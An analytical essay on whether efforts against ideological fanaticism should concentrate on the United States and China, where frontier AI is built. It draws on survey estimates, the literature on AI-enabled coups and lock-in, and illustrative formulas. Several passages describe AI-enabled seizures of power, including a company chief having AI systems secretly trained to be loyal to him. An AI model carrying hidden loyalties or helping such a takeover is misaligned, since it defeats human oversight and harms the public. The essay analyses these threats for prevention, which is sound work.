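# Should efforts against fanaticism focus on the countries that build frontier AI?

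## What ideological fanaticism is, where it is found and why advanced AI raises the stakes

Ideological fanaticism combines dogmatic certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Nazism, Stalinism and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia are standard examples. Much of the research on fanaticism concerns past atrocities or present-day terrorism. A smaller group of researchers and donors worries mainly about the future, because they expect AI to give whoever controls it more power than any past government had.

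The countries with the most fanatics are mostly not the ones that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. By one rough worldwide estimate, the largest groups of fanatics live in sub-Saharan Africa and in Muslim-majority countries, while nearly all frontier AI comes from the United States and China. A donor could fund work against fanaticism either where many fanatics live, in countries such as Nigeria or Pakistan, or where companies develop frontier AI. How much weight to give the location of AI development depends on why AI would make fanaticism more dangerous, and that depends on what fanatics want.

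### Certainty, enmity and violence

The three-part definition comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long essay that David Althaus and colleagues (2026) posted in February on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They treat fanaticism as a matter of degree on each component and consider it most dangerous where all three are high.

Nazism had all three components early. Adolf Hitler published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and the book already expressed complete certainty about racial theory, divided humanity into superior Aryans and subhuman enemies, and openly advocated violence. His deputy Rudolf Hess later added the rule that the Führer is always right. The government they built murdered six million Jews. The danger shrinks if any one component is missing. Althaus and colleagues imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi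 beliefs only as probabilities and revises them when the evidence changes, so somebody could argue him out of them. Someone without the hatred has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but will not use violence does little to act on it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that feeling certain of something while believing that most others disagree helps to produce fanaticism, and is not only a symptom of it. In experiments reported in *Discordant knowing* (Gollwitzer, Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues, 2022), participants who were led into this state about a US presidential election or the morality of abortion became more fanatical on those topics. Opponents of vaccination with fanatical views and followers of a fanatical religious group also showed more of this state than other people did. None of this evidence is on the scale of a mass movement.

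Strong conviction alone is not fanaticism. Martin Luther King firmly held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

Authoritarianism is also distinct from fanaticism, though the two often go together. "Authoritarian" describes how rulers run a state, while "fanatical" describes what people believe and want. A government can jail its critics for cynical reasons, and a fanatic can live in a democracy. Althaus and colleagues reviewed the large episodes of mass violence since 1800 and attributed 174 million deaths, 69% of the total, to fanatical actors. Of those, 138 million occurred under totalitarian regimes, which control private life and belief as well as politics. They focus on fanaticism rather than totalitarianism because, they argue, the beliefs tend to come first. Hitler, Lenin and Mao were all fanatics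 years before they ruled a state. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge that they are not historians, and they made the classifications themselves, so the percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for an unrelated idea, the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous benefit can outweigh any modest benefit that is certain. This view may be wrong, but holding it doesn't require hating anyone. Suppose one option saves a thousand lives for sure, and another has a one in a trillion chance of saving ten quadrillion. A fanatic in this sense would choose the second because it saves ten thousand lives on average.

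People disagree about how much of history's violence to blame on ideology. Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, calls it myopic to look for a single cause of social discord, and Althaus and colleagues themselves list economic collapse, power-seeking and old grievances alongside fanaticism. One reader of their essay argued that the Mongols killed on a vast scale simply to build an empire, and that many wars blamed on ideology would have happened anyway because one side was strong enough to win. This view implies that the aim should be to prevent imbalances of power. One co-author replied that a pure conqueror can bargain and change his mind, and has no reason to want his victims to suffer forever. That reply is only partly convincing about the past, since the Mongols' victims died regardless of the motive. It is more convincing about a future in which a ruler faces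 very few practical limits on what he can do.

### Why an obedient AI could make things worse

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in history. That much suffering becomes possible if civilisation spreads into space, or if people create huge numbers of digital minds (computer programs that can feel). An s-risk is "agential" when someone intends the harm. Suffering can also be a by-product of something else that people want, or arise in nature without anyone causing it.

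Althaus and colleagues expect intended harm to matter most in the long run. Better technology gives people more control over events, so outcomes depend more on what powerful people want and less on accident. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen steeply since 1800, largely for this reason. But this trend doesn't quite show that intended harm will matter most, because technology can also increase harm that is a by-product of other aims. Factory farming kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, by the essay's figure, though the people who run it and buy from it bear the animals no ill will. Still, the case for working against fanaticism requires only that intended harm could be a substantial part of the total, not that it exceed every other kind.

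Fanatics seem more likely than most people to inflict extreme suffering deliberately. Althaus wrote in an earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict such suffering on "wrongdoers", and that this category can include everyone outside the ideology.

Connecting fanaticism with AI requires three terms. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Control is the power to decide what people use an AI system for, regardless of who built it or where it runs, so a government could control a system that a foreign company made. Lock-in is when values or institutions become practically impossible to change.

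Fanatical regimes have often been hard to overthrow from within. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A regime with transformative AI could monitor and persuade its population far more thoroughly, which would make an uprising even harder. Althaus and colleagues suggest that radical life extension, or a working computer copy of a ruler's brain, might also stop death from ending a ruler's hold on power.

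Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, meaning AI that does what the person in charge of it wants. Achieving this would not settle who that person is. Tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* that if the organisation building a superintelligence solves the technical problem of alignment, it can choose what the AI aims for, and that without a commitment to the common good, its members will choose whatever they personally favour.

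For someone whose main concern is suffering, an AI that obeys a fanatic could be worse than one that obeys nobody. An AI that obeys nobody might pursue a goal that has nothing to do with people, as in the traditional example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. It may kill everyone, but it has no reason to keep anyone alive in pain. A fanatic who believes his enemies deserve torment does have such a reason, and an AI that works exactly as its makers intended would obey him. This comparison assumes that the disobedient AI is indifferent to people, but an AI with its own goals could instead turn out vengeful or fairly kind.

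One hope is to build AI that serves what its owner would want after learning more and thinking longer, since a fanatic might give up his fanaticism in the process. Althaus and colleagues doubt this would work, because many fanatics reject the premise that learning more should change their beliefs. Such people may wish they were more devout and less wavering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, once argued more hopefully that a terrorist group careful enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to see that it should not simply program in its own commandments. But that argument doesn't cover a group that stole or adapted someone else's system, because it wouldn't have had to learn that humility to get the technology.

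A different approach is to align AI with written principles instead of with any person's wishes. That helps if reasonable people write the principles, but a fanatic with enough influence could choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf* instead.

### Where the fanatics are

Nobody has counted fanatics directly, so Althaus and colleagues used support for ideological violence as a stand-in. They reasoned that people who endorse violence against a group must already feel sure the group deserves it. They compiled existing surveys one ideology at a time.

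| Ideology | Estimated number of fanatics | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalism | 200–250 million | An extrapolation that about 15% of Africa's 700 million Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justifiable; about 20% of US adults agree that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over American society |
| Radical Islam | About 400 million | Surveys in 39 countries, from which about 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam and about 150 million see suicide bombing in its defence as sometimes or often justifiable |
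| Extreme ethno-nationalism | 50–400 million | Very little usable survey data |
| Radical communism and left-wing extremism | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers, plus movements elsewhere |

The rows add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion. After allowing for people who belong in more than one row, the paper's estimate is 500 million to 1 billion, or roughly 6–12% of humanity. As a check, the paper cites Gallup polling from 2008 to 2010, which implies that about 760 million adults thought it sometimes justifiable for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians.

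That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the surveys behind it are weak evidence. The African survey dates from 2008–2009 and the main survey of Muslims from 2013. The American question does not mention violence, and its results would make the United States about twice as fanatical as the world as a whole, which is a good reason to doubt them as a measure of fanaticism. People may also voice more support for violence to a pollster than they would act on, or hide views they hold.

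For a donor, the geography matters more than the total. About 100 million of the people in the estimate are African Christians, and most of the 400 million Muslims live in countries that build no frontier AI. In the US the count is about 50 million, based on the loose question about dominion, and in China it is perhaps 5 to 25 million party members. The number of ethno-nationalists could be 50 million or 400 million. The estimate does not divide them by country, but a good share could live in countries that build frontier AI.

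Fanatical individuals matter less if they never control a state. Althaus and colleagues name only three authoritarian states whose governing ideologies they consider clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of world GDP. The Houthis, who hold much of northern Yemen, would qualify on ideology but do not run a recognised state. Neither China nor the United States, the two countries that build frontier AI, is on the list. Althaus and colleagues describe China's government as authoritarian and insistent on ideological conformity, but pragmatic since it gave up Mao's policies. They describe the United States as a democracy under strain, where the main political camps increasingly treat their contest as a fight for survival. They add that they are not experts on these countries and that reasonable observers will disagree.

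Iran, which accounts for most of both percentages, has changed since the essay appeared. US and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, sixteen days after publication, and a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Mojtaba has issued written messages but has not appeared in public. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he missed even his father's main funeral ceremonies. By mid-November, six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decision-making, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026). They may be as fanatical as the elder Khamenei, or they may be careerists who still repeat the slogans. Iran's classification rested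 partly on the elder Khamenei's words and authority, so it needs to be reassessed.

### A survey about hell

Support for violence is a poor guide to the preference that matters most for agential s-risks, the wish that enemies suffer forever, so Althaus and colleagues asked about that wish directly. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them for analysis. They excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age or gave percentages that badly contradicted each other. Percentages counted as contradictory if the share of humanity that a person said deserves an extremely happy life and the share they said deserves unbearable pain forever added up to more than 110%.

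For the main question, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Two further questions guarded against careless answers. In one, respondents chose how long the most evil people should endure unbearable pain, from "Not at all" through minutes and hours up to "Forever". The other was the question about the share of humanity that deserves such pain forever. Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with the statement, chose "Forever", and put the deserving share at 1% or more.

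In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% of the retained respondents met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The survey also included two other statements, that society should have a system for inflicting unbearable pain forever on people who deserve it, and that the respondent would create one if able. The figures for these were somewhat lower, with the same split between the countries. Agreement with the hell statement correlated moderately with sadism and with several measures of fanaticism, such as the belief that some sources of knowledge are always correct and that nobody should ever doubt them.

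Random clicking cannot easily explain numbers this high. A person answering at random would meet all three criteria about 4% of the time, because three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, "Forever" was one of eleven options, and nearly every position on the percentage slider is at least 1%. The results were also similar under looser and stricter rules for which respondents to keep, although answers were a little less punitive under the strictest rules.

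It is less clear what this agreement means. Some respondents may have answered in a hurry, just to express disapproval of evil people. Others may like hell as a deterrent without wanting anyone to be in it. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans build a hell, and most Christians and Muslims would regard the idea as blasphemy. Ordinarily, agreeing with such a statement on a form is also far from acting on it. But Althaus and colleagues point out that powerful AI could make acting on it easier, if a system asks its owner what he wants and then carries out the answer.

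The survey's data are too weak to support a choice between countries, although they put China, a builder country, well above the United States and put Pakistan level with Britain. The retained sample averages about 180 people per country, so chance can move a figure of 20% by about six points in either direction. The team recruited its American and British respondents through one online panel company, Prolific, and those in the other four countries through another, Positly, so differences between the countries are mixed up with differences between the panels. Professional translators prepared the questions, but "evil" and "deserve" may still carry different weight in Mandarin, Turkish or Arabic.

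The problem is clearest in Pakistan, where the low score may reflect inconsistent answers more than mild opinions. Only 13% of respondents there passed the filters, the lowest rate of the six countries. Of those who passed, 51% agreed with the hell statement, about the same as in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey and far above the 18–20% in the United States and Britain. The figure fell to 25% after adding the condition that they also chose "Forever", and to 10.5% after adding the last condition. The American figure has a different bias. Among US respondents from Prolific, 39% called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% in a US sample from Positly, which is much closer to what representative surveys find.

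## The case for concentrating on the United States and China

A donor who ranked countries by the number of fanatics living in them would start in places like Nigeria and Pakistan. The argument for concentration ranks countries by how likely people there are to end up controlling transformative AI. That puts the United States first, China second and nearly everywhere else far behind. Several writers on AI and political power accept parts of this argument, but no one seems to have defended a strict version at length, in which other countries get almost nothing. The version below is a reconstruction:

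1. Transformative AI may settle which values shape the world for a very long time.
2. Only a few people will control it.
3. Those people are in the United States and China.
4. So the values of the people who hold power in those two countries, or could take it, matter far more than anyone else's.
5. Effort against fanaticism should therefore go where it changes those values.

The claims about lock-in, how few people will control AI and where those people live are factual predictions. Nobody can check them yet, but whether they are true doesn't depend on anyone's values. The claim about whose values "matter" is partly a moral judgement, because it assumes that suffering in the distant future counts about as much as suffering now. A donor who gives priority to people alive today could accept every factual claim and still fund work in Nigeria, since a fanatical militia can kill people without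 AI. The conclusion about where effort should go is also a judgement, and it depends on a factual claim missing from the list, that outsiders with money can change anything in the two countries.

### Whether AI could fix values in place

Rulers today need soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could remove this check. If machines did the work and the fighting, people would have no labour to withhold and no force to match the government's, so strikes and uprisings would stop working. A government run by AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after he died. And if one power dominated the world, no foreign army could remove it.

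This story is plausible, but some of its proponents consider it underdeveloped. Holden Karnofsky has argued in a long series of blog posts that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case and described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". 80,000 Hours refers readers to *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, for a fuller treatment.

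Doubt about lock-in doesn't help much in choosing between countries on AI grounds. If there is only a one in ten chance that AI locks anything in for long, the long-run value of work shrinks by the same factor in the United States and Pakistan. But the doubt makes helping people now relatively more important, which favours the places where fanatics are killing people today.

### From a few people to the whole world

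*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a handful of people could use advanced AI to take over a country. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and considers systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as military planning, hacking and weapons design. A head of state could push the army to adopt robots that obey him personally. The chief executive of an AI company could have its systems secretly make the next generation loyal to him, and the army might then buy that generation. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to outplan everyone else. Even without AI, 60 soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. The United States is far harder to take over, but Davidson and his co-authors think that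 AI of this kind would make coups possible even in established democracies.

Forethought's report also comes close to the two-country premise. It warns that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI, "currently the US, possibly China in future", could end with the coup's leaders controlling the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests in a footnote that someone who seized power over the United States or China could go on to dominate the world if that country also led in AI. Both claims depend on the country having a large lead in AI. Neither is about fanatics, since a coup leader may simply want power.

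World dominance requires a decisive lead, one large enough for its holder to stop all rivals from catching up or resisting. Military superiority is one way to get it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson explores another, economic growth, in an analysis he labels speculative. If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But advanced AI might make growth speed up as an economy gets larger and its technology improves. Suppose an economy of size 200 grows by 10% in a year while an economy of size 100 grows by 5%. The larger economy goes from twice the size of the smaller to about 2.1 times. If its growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens faster each year, and the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

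Forethought concludes that the leading country could manage this only if it tried hard. According to 80,000 Hours, the country would have to start with more than half of world output, and no country now has more than about a quarter. It would also have to give up much of what it gains from trade, prevent its technology from leaking, and ignore the risk that a faction at home would later use the same strategy against everyone else.

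None of this reasoning is specific to the United States or China. One reader, commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in AI improving itself, and if other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade. So the case for concentrating on these two countries depends on who is ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to matter. At present the leading companies are American, and Althaus and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up by their own efforts, although such regimes might steal a system.

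The argument for concentration is weaker if no one gets a decisive lead, because a country far behind the leader could still have enough power to do enormous harm. Althaus and colleagues report that in January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would leave a world with several powers. They worry that fanatics in such a world could permanently control a small part of everything humanity reaches, and note that even 1% of the accessible universe could contain astronomical suffering.

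### How far its supporters go

Althaus and colleagues apply a similar argument to fanaticism. They argue that protecting American democracy "seems crucial" for reducing long-term risks, including those from fanatics, because the United States is the most powerful country and leads in AI. They add that preventing democratic decline in India and across Europe is important too, since other powerful democracies may also influence the long-run future. In this mild version of the argument, leadership in AI helps set priorities but doesn't rule out any region. They would also rather protect American institutions than add to American power, since the country is already the strongest and might not remain a liberal democracy.

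*Destabilization of the United States* (Yelnats, 2024) makes an earlier and more alarmed case for putting the United States first. Yelnats drafted the essay in 2022 for a competition run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and published an extended version in July 2024, the day after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump. Yelnats uses "destabilization" to mean authoritarian rule or civil conflict. The 2022 draft put the chance of this within ten years at about 60%, and gave 15% as the lowest reasonable figure. Part of the argument is that the United States is home to the main centres of AI safety work, and that an authoritarian president might develop AI recklessly to suppress opponents or compete with other powers.

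But AI is only one of several grounds in the essay. Yelnats considers the effect on climate change the most significant consequence, and also discusses nuclear war, pandemics and the loss of charitable funding. If these arguments are right, there is good reason to focus on the United States but no particular reason to put China second. The essay is also more about instability than fanaticism.

Althaus and colleagues, the writers closest to the argument, also give reasons to doubt its last step, that effort should go where it changes values. They say that none of the political measures they discuss does exceptionally well on importance, tractability and neglectedness taken together. They expect more from measures aimed at AI itself, such as better protection against the theft of AI models and safeguards against coups. These measures would keep fanatics away from powerful AI without changing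 their minds. Much of the work would have to happen in the United States because the companies are there, so a donor could fund work where AI is developed without trying to change American political values.

80,000 Hours draws a different lesson from the same facts and proposes, among other things, building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more actors can run AI systems. If too much depends on who governs one country, reducing that dependence may be as useful as improving that country's government.

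### A formula for comparing countries

The argument is easier to examine as a product of three numbers:

S = p × r × t

Here p is the chance that actors in a given country control decisive AI, meaning AI that gives them a decisive lead. r is the chance that fanatics gain that control if the country's actors have it, and t is the proportion by which a million dollars of work reduces r. The chance that fanatics control decisive AI through that country is then p × r, and a million dollars lowers this chance by S = p × r × t. Donors can use S to compare countries.

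All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Country | p | r | t | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| China | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A third country | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the American case, fanatics have a 4% chance of controlling decisive AI (0.80 × 0.05), and spending $1 million lowers that chance by 4 in a million. If further spending worked equally well, $100 million would cut r by 1%, from 5% to 4.95%, and the overall chance from 4% to 3.96%. That is a small change for a lot of money, but someone who thinks the harm would be astronomical may still think it well worth the money.

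The third country comes out ahead of China, even though China's p is 75 times larger. Fanatics are four times as likely to take control in the third country, and money spent there reduces that risk 25 times as effectively. Together these give the third country a 100 to 1 advantage, slightly more than China's 75 to 1 advantage in p. So before making China a priority because of its control over AI, a donor also needs some reason to think that work on China would succeed.

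China would rank above the third country if its t were 0.00003 instead of 0.00002, and nobody can estimate t that precisely. The United States leads by a larger margin in this example, since either its p or its t could fall to a twentieth of its value before the third country caught up. But that margin comes from invented numbers. An extra million dollars may achieve less in the United States than the table assumes, because American foundations already spend heavily on democracy.

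The formula includes only the chance of a fanatic controlling decisive AI, so it leaves out the value of preventing an ordinary massacre. It also treats every fanatical takeover as equally bad, although a fanatic who wants his enemies to suffer forever is worse than one who wants only to rule them. Finally, it assumes a single winner. If several powers lasted, p would have to become something like the share of the future that each country is likely to control.

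### Why short timelines strengthen the case

The sooner transformative AI arrives, the more likely it is that the countries leading today will still be ahead. Other countries will have less time to build data centres, train researchers or copy what the leaders have done, and there will be less time for alliances and governments to change. Althaus and colleagues think transformative AI may arrive very soon, perhaps by 2030.

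Suppose the table's values of p describe a world in which transformative AI arrives within three years. If it takes twenty years instead, the values might be 0.50 for the United States, 0.30 for China and 0.02 for the third country (these numbers are also invented). With r and t unchanged, S would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the United States, 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for China and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the third country. S for the United States would then be 1.25 times that of the third country, down from twenty times, even though the third country would still have only a 2% chance of controlling decisive AI.

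Timelines also affect whether current politics matters in the long run. Althaus and colleagues argue that if transformative AI comes within a decade, the politics of this period could have a lasting influence. Otherwise, swings in political opinion might mostly cancel out over centuries, and someone who cares about the distant future would have little reason to worry about the next few elections. Althaus and colleagues also expect fanatics to fall behind over time, because dogma hinders science and intolerance makes it hard to keep allies. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, for example, failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". If transformative AI arrives early, such weaknesses will have less time to take effect.

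However, short timelines reduce what slow work can achieve. For the United States, Althaus and colleagues discuss proportional representation and fusion voting, which lets several parties endorse the same candidate. Both are meant to give politicians less reason to treat the other side as evil. Even if they work, they would take years of campaigning, new laws and several elections to change who holds power. If transformative AI arrives first, t for that work is close to zero, however large p is. Short timelines therefore favour working in the United States, but on quick measures, such as audits that check AI systems for secret loyalties, rather than on attempts to change what millions of people believe.

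### Backsliding in a democracy, a change of course in a one-party state

The table gives the United States and China the same r, but fanatics would come to power in different ways in the two countries. In the United States they would have to win control of a democracy and dismantle it, or seize power in a coup. Althaus and colleagues think democracies are much harder to turn into totalitarian states than authoritarian regimes are. Anyone trying to do this in a democracy has to get rid of courts, legislatures and other checks, and overcome the public's expectation of personal liberty.

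Democracies have failed in this way before. In Germany, the Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933, and each movement used the other's street violence to justify its own. Althaus and colleagues see far milder versions of this pattern in some Western countries today, which is why they connect political polarisation with fanaticism. Voters who believe the other party will destroy the country have a reason to excuse almost anything their own side does.

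A coup would not require much public support if AI systems replaced the people whose cooperation a plotter normally needs. In that case r depends on the beliefs of a few executives, officials and officers, and can be calculated as the chance that someone seizes power multiplied by the chance that this person is a fanatic. For example, a 25% chance of a seizure and a 20% chance that the person is a fanatic would give an r of 5%. Forethought concentrate on preventing the seizure, whoever attempts it, and recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Althaus and colleagues suspect that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but they expect far worse results when such people succeed. Safeguards against coups would therefore reduce the risk from fanatics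 without anyone having to identify them in advance.

In China, the main uncertainty is whether the Communist Party will stay pragmatic. Althaus and colleagues find its secular outlook somewhat reassuring because it lacks the religious fanaticism that may pose some of the worst risks. But the Party moved away from Mao's policies while staying in power, and it could presumably move back. An authoritarian government already has the institutions of central control, so a fanatical leader would mainly need to strengthen them. The beliefs of the few people at the top therefore matter more than they would in a country with independent courts and competitive elections.

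It is hard to say how likely such a change is. Althaus and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 85% of Chinese people viewed Mao with reverence and respect, but a person can revere the founder of the state without wanting another Cultural Revolution. Chinese respondents to the survey about hell were more punitive than American ones, but their answers are weak evidence of what the people who would make decisions about AI believe.

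Foreign donors also have few ways to influence the Party. Althaus and colleagues warn that American efforts to reform illiberal countries have often done harm, and they prefer cooperation to pressure where possible. A foreign campaign against fanaticism in China might persuade officials that outsiders want to overthrow them, which would strengthen the fanatics it was meant to weaken. This is the main reason to give China a low t.

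Reducing the rivalry between China and the United States may be more promising than trying to change China from outside. War tends to help extremists, because propaganda spreads hatred, defeat leaves resentment, and governments use the emergency to suspend ordinary limits on their power. By a rough count from Althaus and colleagues, more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great power conflicts or as a direct result of them. But cooperation also has risks. If Washington dropped its limits on selling advanced chips to China, tensions might ease, but an authoritarian government would get more computing power.

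Work on the rivalry between the United States and China would count towards both countries. Suppose a million dollars spent on it cut r by a proportion of 0.00002 in each, the same low figure that the table gives for work on China alone. The gain would be 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ through the United States and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ through China, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ in total. That is nearly five times the figure for the third country, and most of it comes from the American side. It is doubtful that a million dollars could achieve even this much. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic advisory group, treats competition between the strongest states as a root cause of catastrophic risk in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, and finds that the problem receives little targeted philanthropic money. But its biggest concern is tractability, because states have strong incentives to compete and people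 inside their governments have incentives to encourage competition.

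## The case for spreading effort across more countries

The formula S = p × r × t counts a country only if people there might gain a decisive lead in AI. A fanatical government that got powerful AI five years after the leaders would add nothing to the total, however much harm it did. The case for spreading effort more widely is that this leaves out too much of the risk. Late adopters may have dangerous AI too. Governments that are friendly or pragmatic today may not stay that way. And ideologies spread across borders, so fanatics in a country with no AI industry can still influence a country that has one.

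### Dangerous without being ahead

A government that wants to conquer its rivals needs better AI than they have, but one that wants to watch all its own citizens needs only AI that is good enough for the job, even if companies elsewhere have something better. The same is true of a group that wants to design a virus. Althaus and colleagues mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. A similar group with a capable AI model might get further, and it could work from almost any country.

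The leading countries could use their better AI for defence, for example to detect a new virus early and quickly produce a vaccine. But such defences would do little for people living under a fanatical government, who would need someone to intervene.

Fanatics could also get such AI without building it. They could steal a model, download an open-weight one, whose trained parameters are public, or get one from an ally. As the Second World War turned against the Nazis, they shared rocket and jet designs with Japan and tried to send uranium. Althaus and colleagues suggest that the losing side in a conflict between the United States and China might share its AI in the same way, out of desperation or spite. How much this matters depends partly on how far late adopters lag behind the leaders.

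Alliances and governments may change before AI becomes powerful enough to matter. The United States armed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan to weaken the Soviet Union, and some of them later formed the Taliban and al-Qaeda. New ideologies can also grow quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded, and a donor choosing where to work in 1920 could easily have overlooked a small party in Munich. Such surprises could happen even if powerful AI arrives soon, because AI itself could speed them up by disrupting institutions, and people look for certainty when the institutions around them are collapsing.

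### If nobody wins outright

Althaus and colleagues give several reasons to think no single country will dominate the world. The world has had several independent powers throughout history. Even after the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival, North Korea and Iran kept their sovereignty and continued their nuclear programmes. Several American companies and China are now developing advanced AI, and none has an insurmountable lead. If progress is gradual enough, others could reach similar capabilities before anyone dominates, and nuclear weapons might still deter an attack for some time afterwards.

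Strong countries might also choose to leave a fanatical one alone. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, but it can threaten so much damage that nobody invades. Voters may see intervention as a kind of colonialism, or may not care enough about people in distant countries to support it. Some governments may want the fanatics as allies against a third power, as the Western Allies wanted Stalin against Hitler.

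Settling space could make such a division permanent. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers a scenario in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever held a system at the start could then keep it indefinitely, and trade or gifts would change the overall pattern only to a limited extent. But space could also help a single winner. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company with a temporary lead might claim resources in space first. With perhaps a billion times the energy that Earth receives from the sun, it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

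A balance between nations would also have to survive the period when one of them might pull ahead. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists control by one nation, several lasting powers, and catastrophe as the main stable outcomes. According to the paper, it is implausible that several groups would hold a decisive lead at different times without using it to secure their influence over the future. Several powers would therefore last only if nobody got such a lead, or if whoever got it chose to share power.

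In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century. That would leave roughly two thirds of the uncertainty for later centuries, when different countries may be in the lead.

Even if power remained divided among countries, some would matter more than others. Nigeria and Pakistan may both have many fanatics, but Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so other countries would find it much harder to remove a fanatical government there. The argument therefore supports extending efforts to a few states that could hold out against stronger ones more strongly than it supports working everywhere.

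### What the 74% forecast measures

Althaus and colleagues cite a Metaculus forecast of the chance of a multipolar world, one with several powers. It rose from about 50% in 2024 to 67% on 30 August 2025 and 74% on 16 January 2026. The forecast comes from a small group who disagree widely. At an earlier point, Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) stood at 50%, with 54 forecasters and a displayed range of 17% to 74%.

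A bigger problem is that the question concerns AI systems, not countries. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, quotes the question's rules in an online comment. The world counts as a singleton if, within five years of the first transformative AI, the most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world economic output. Every other outcome counts as multipolar.

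If two American companies ran rival systems that each produced 40% of world output, the question would resolve as multipolar, even though nearly all the power was in one country. It would also resolve as multipolar if people still did most of the world's work. It would resolve as a singleton if one American system produced 60% of output, even if dozens of countries shared control, with each government deciding what its own copies did.

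So the 74% is weak evidence about how many countries will hold real power, and the history of nuclear deterrence is probably a better guide. Such forecasts also vary with their wording. The 18 traders on *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, a play-money prediction market, put the chance that a single superintelligence would become more powerful than any government at 64%.

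### Adding late adopters to the formula

To count late adopters, a donor can replace p with a broader weight, w:

w = p + d × q

S = w × r × t

Here q is the chance that a country obtains such AI later, without a decisive lead, and d is the harm that fanatics could then do there, as a fraction of what they could do with a decisive lead. If d is 0.1, ten takeovers of late adopters would be as bad as one takeover of a country with a decisive lead.

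The invented third country had a p of 0.002, an r of 0.2 and a t of 0.0005. If it also has a 30% chance (q) of obtaining such AI later, and d is 0.1, then w = 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.032 and S = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. This S is sixteen times the country's original figure and not far below the United States' 4.0 × 10⁻⁶. Their values of S are equal when d × q is about 0.038, for example if q is 0.38 and d stays at 0.1.

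The United States could also arrive late, but with p at 0.8, the chance of that is at most 0.2. With the same d, this would raise its S only to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. China's S would rise more in proportion, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ if its q is 0.8, but it would still be low because of the assumption that outside money achieves so little there.

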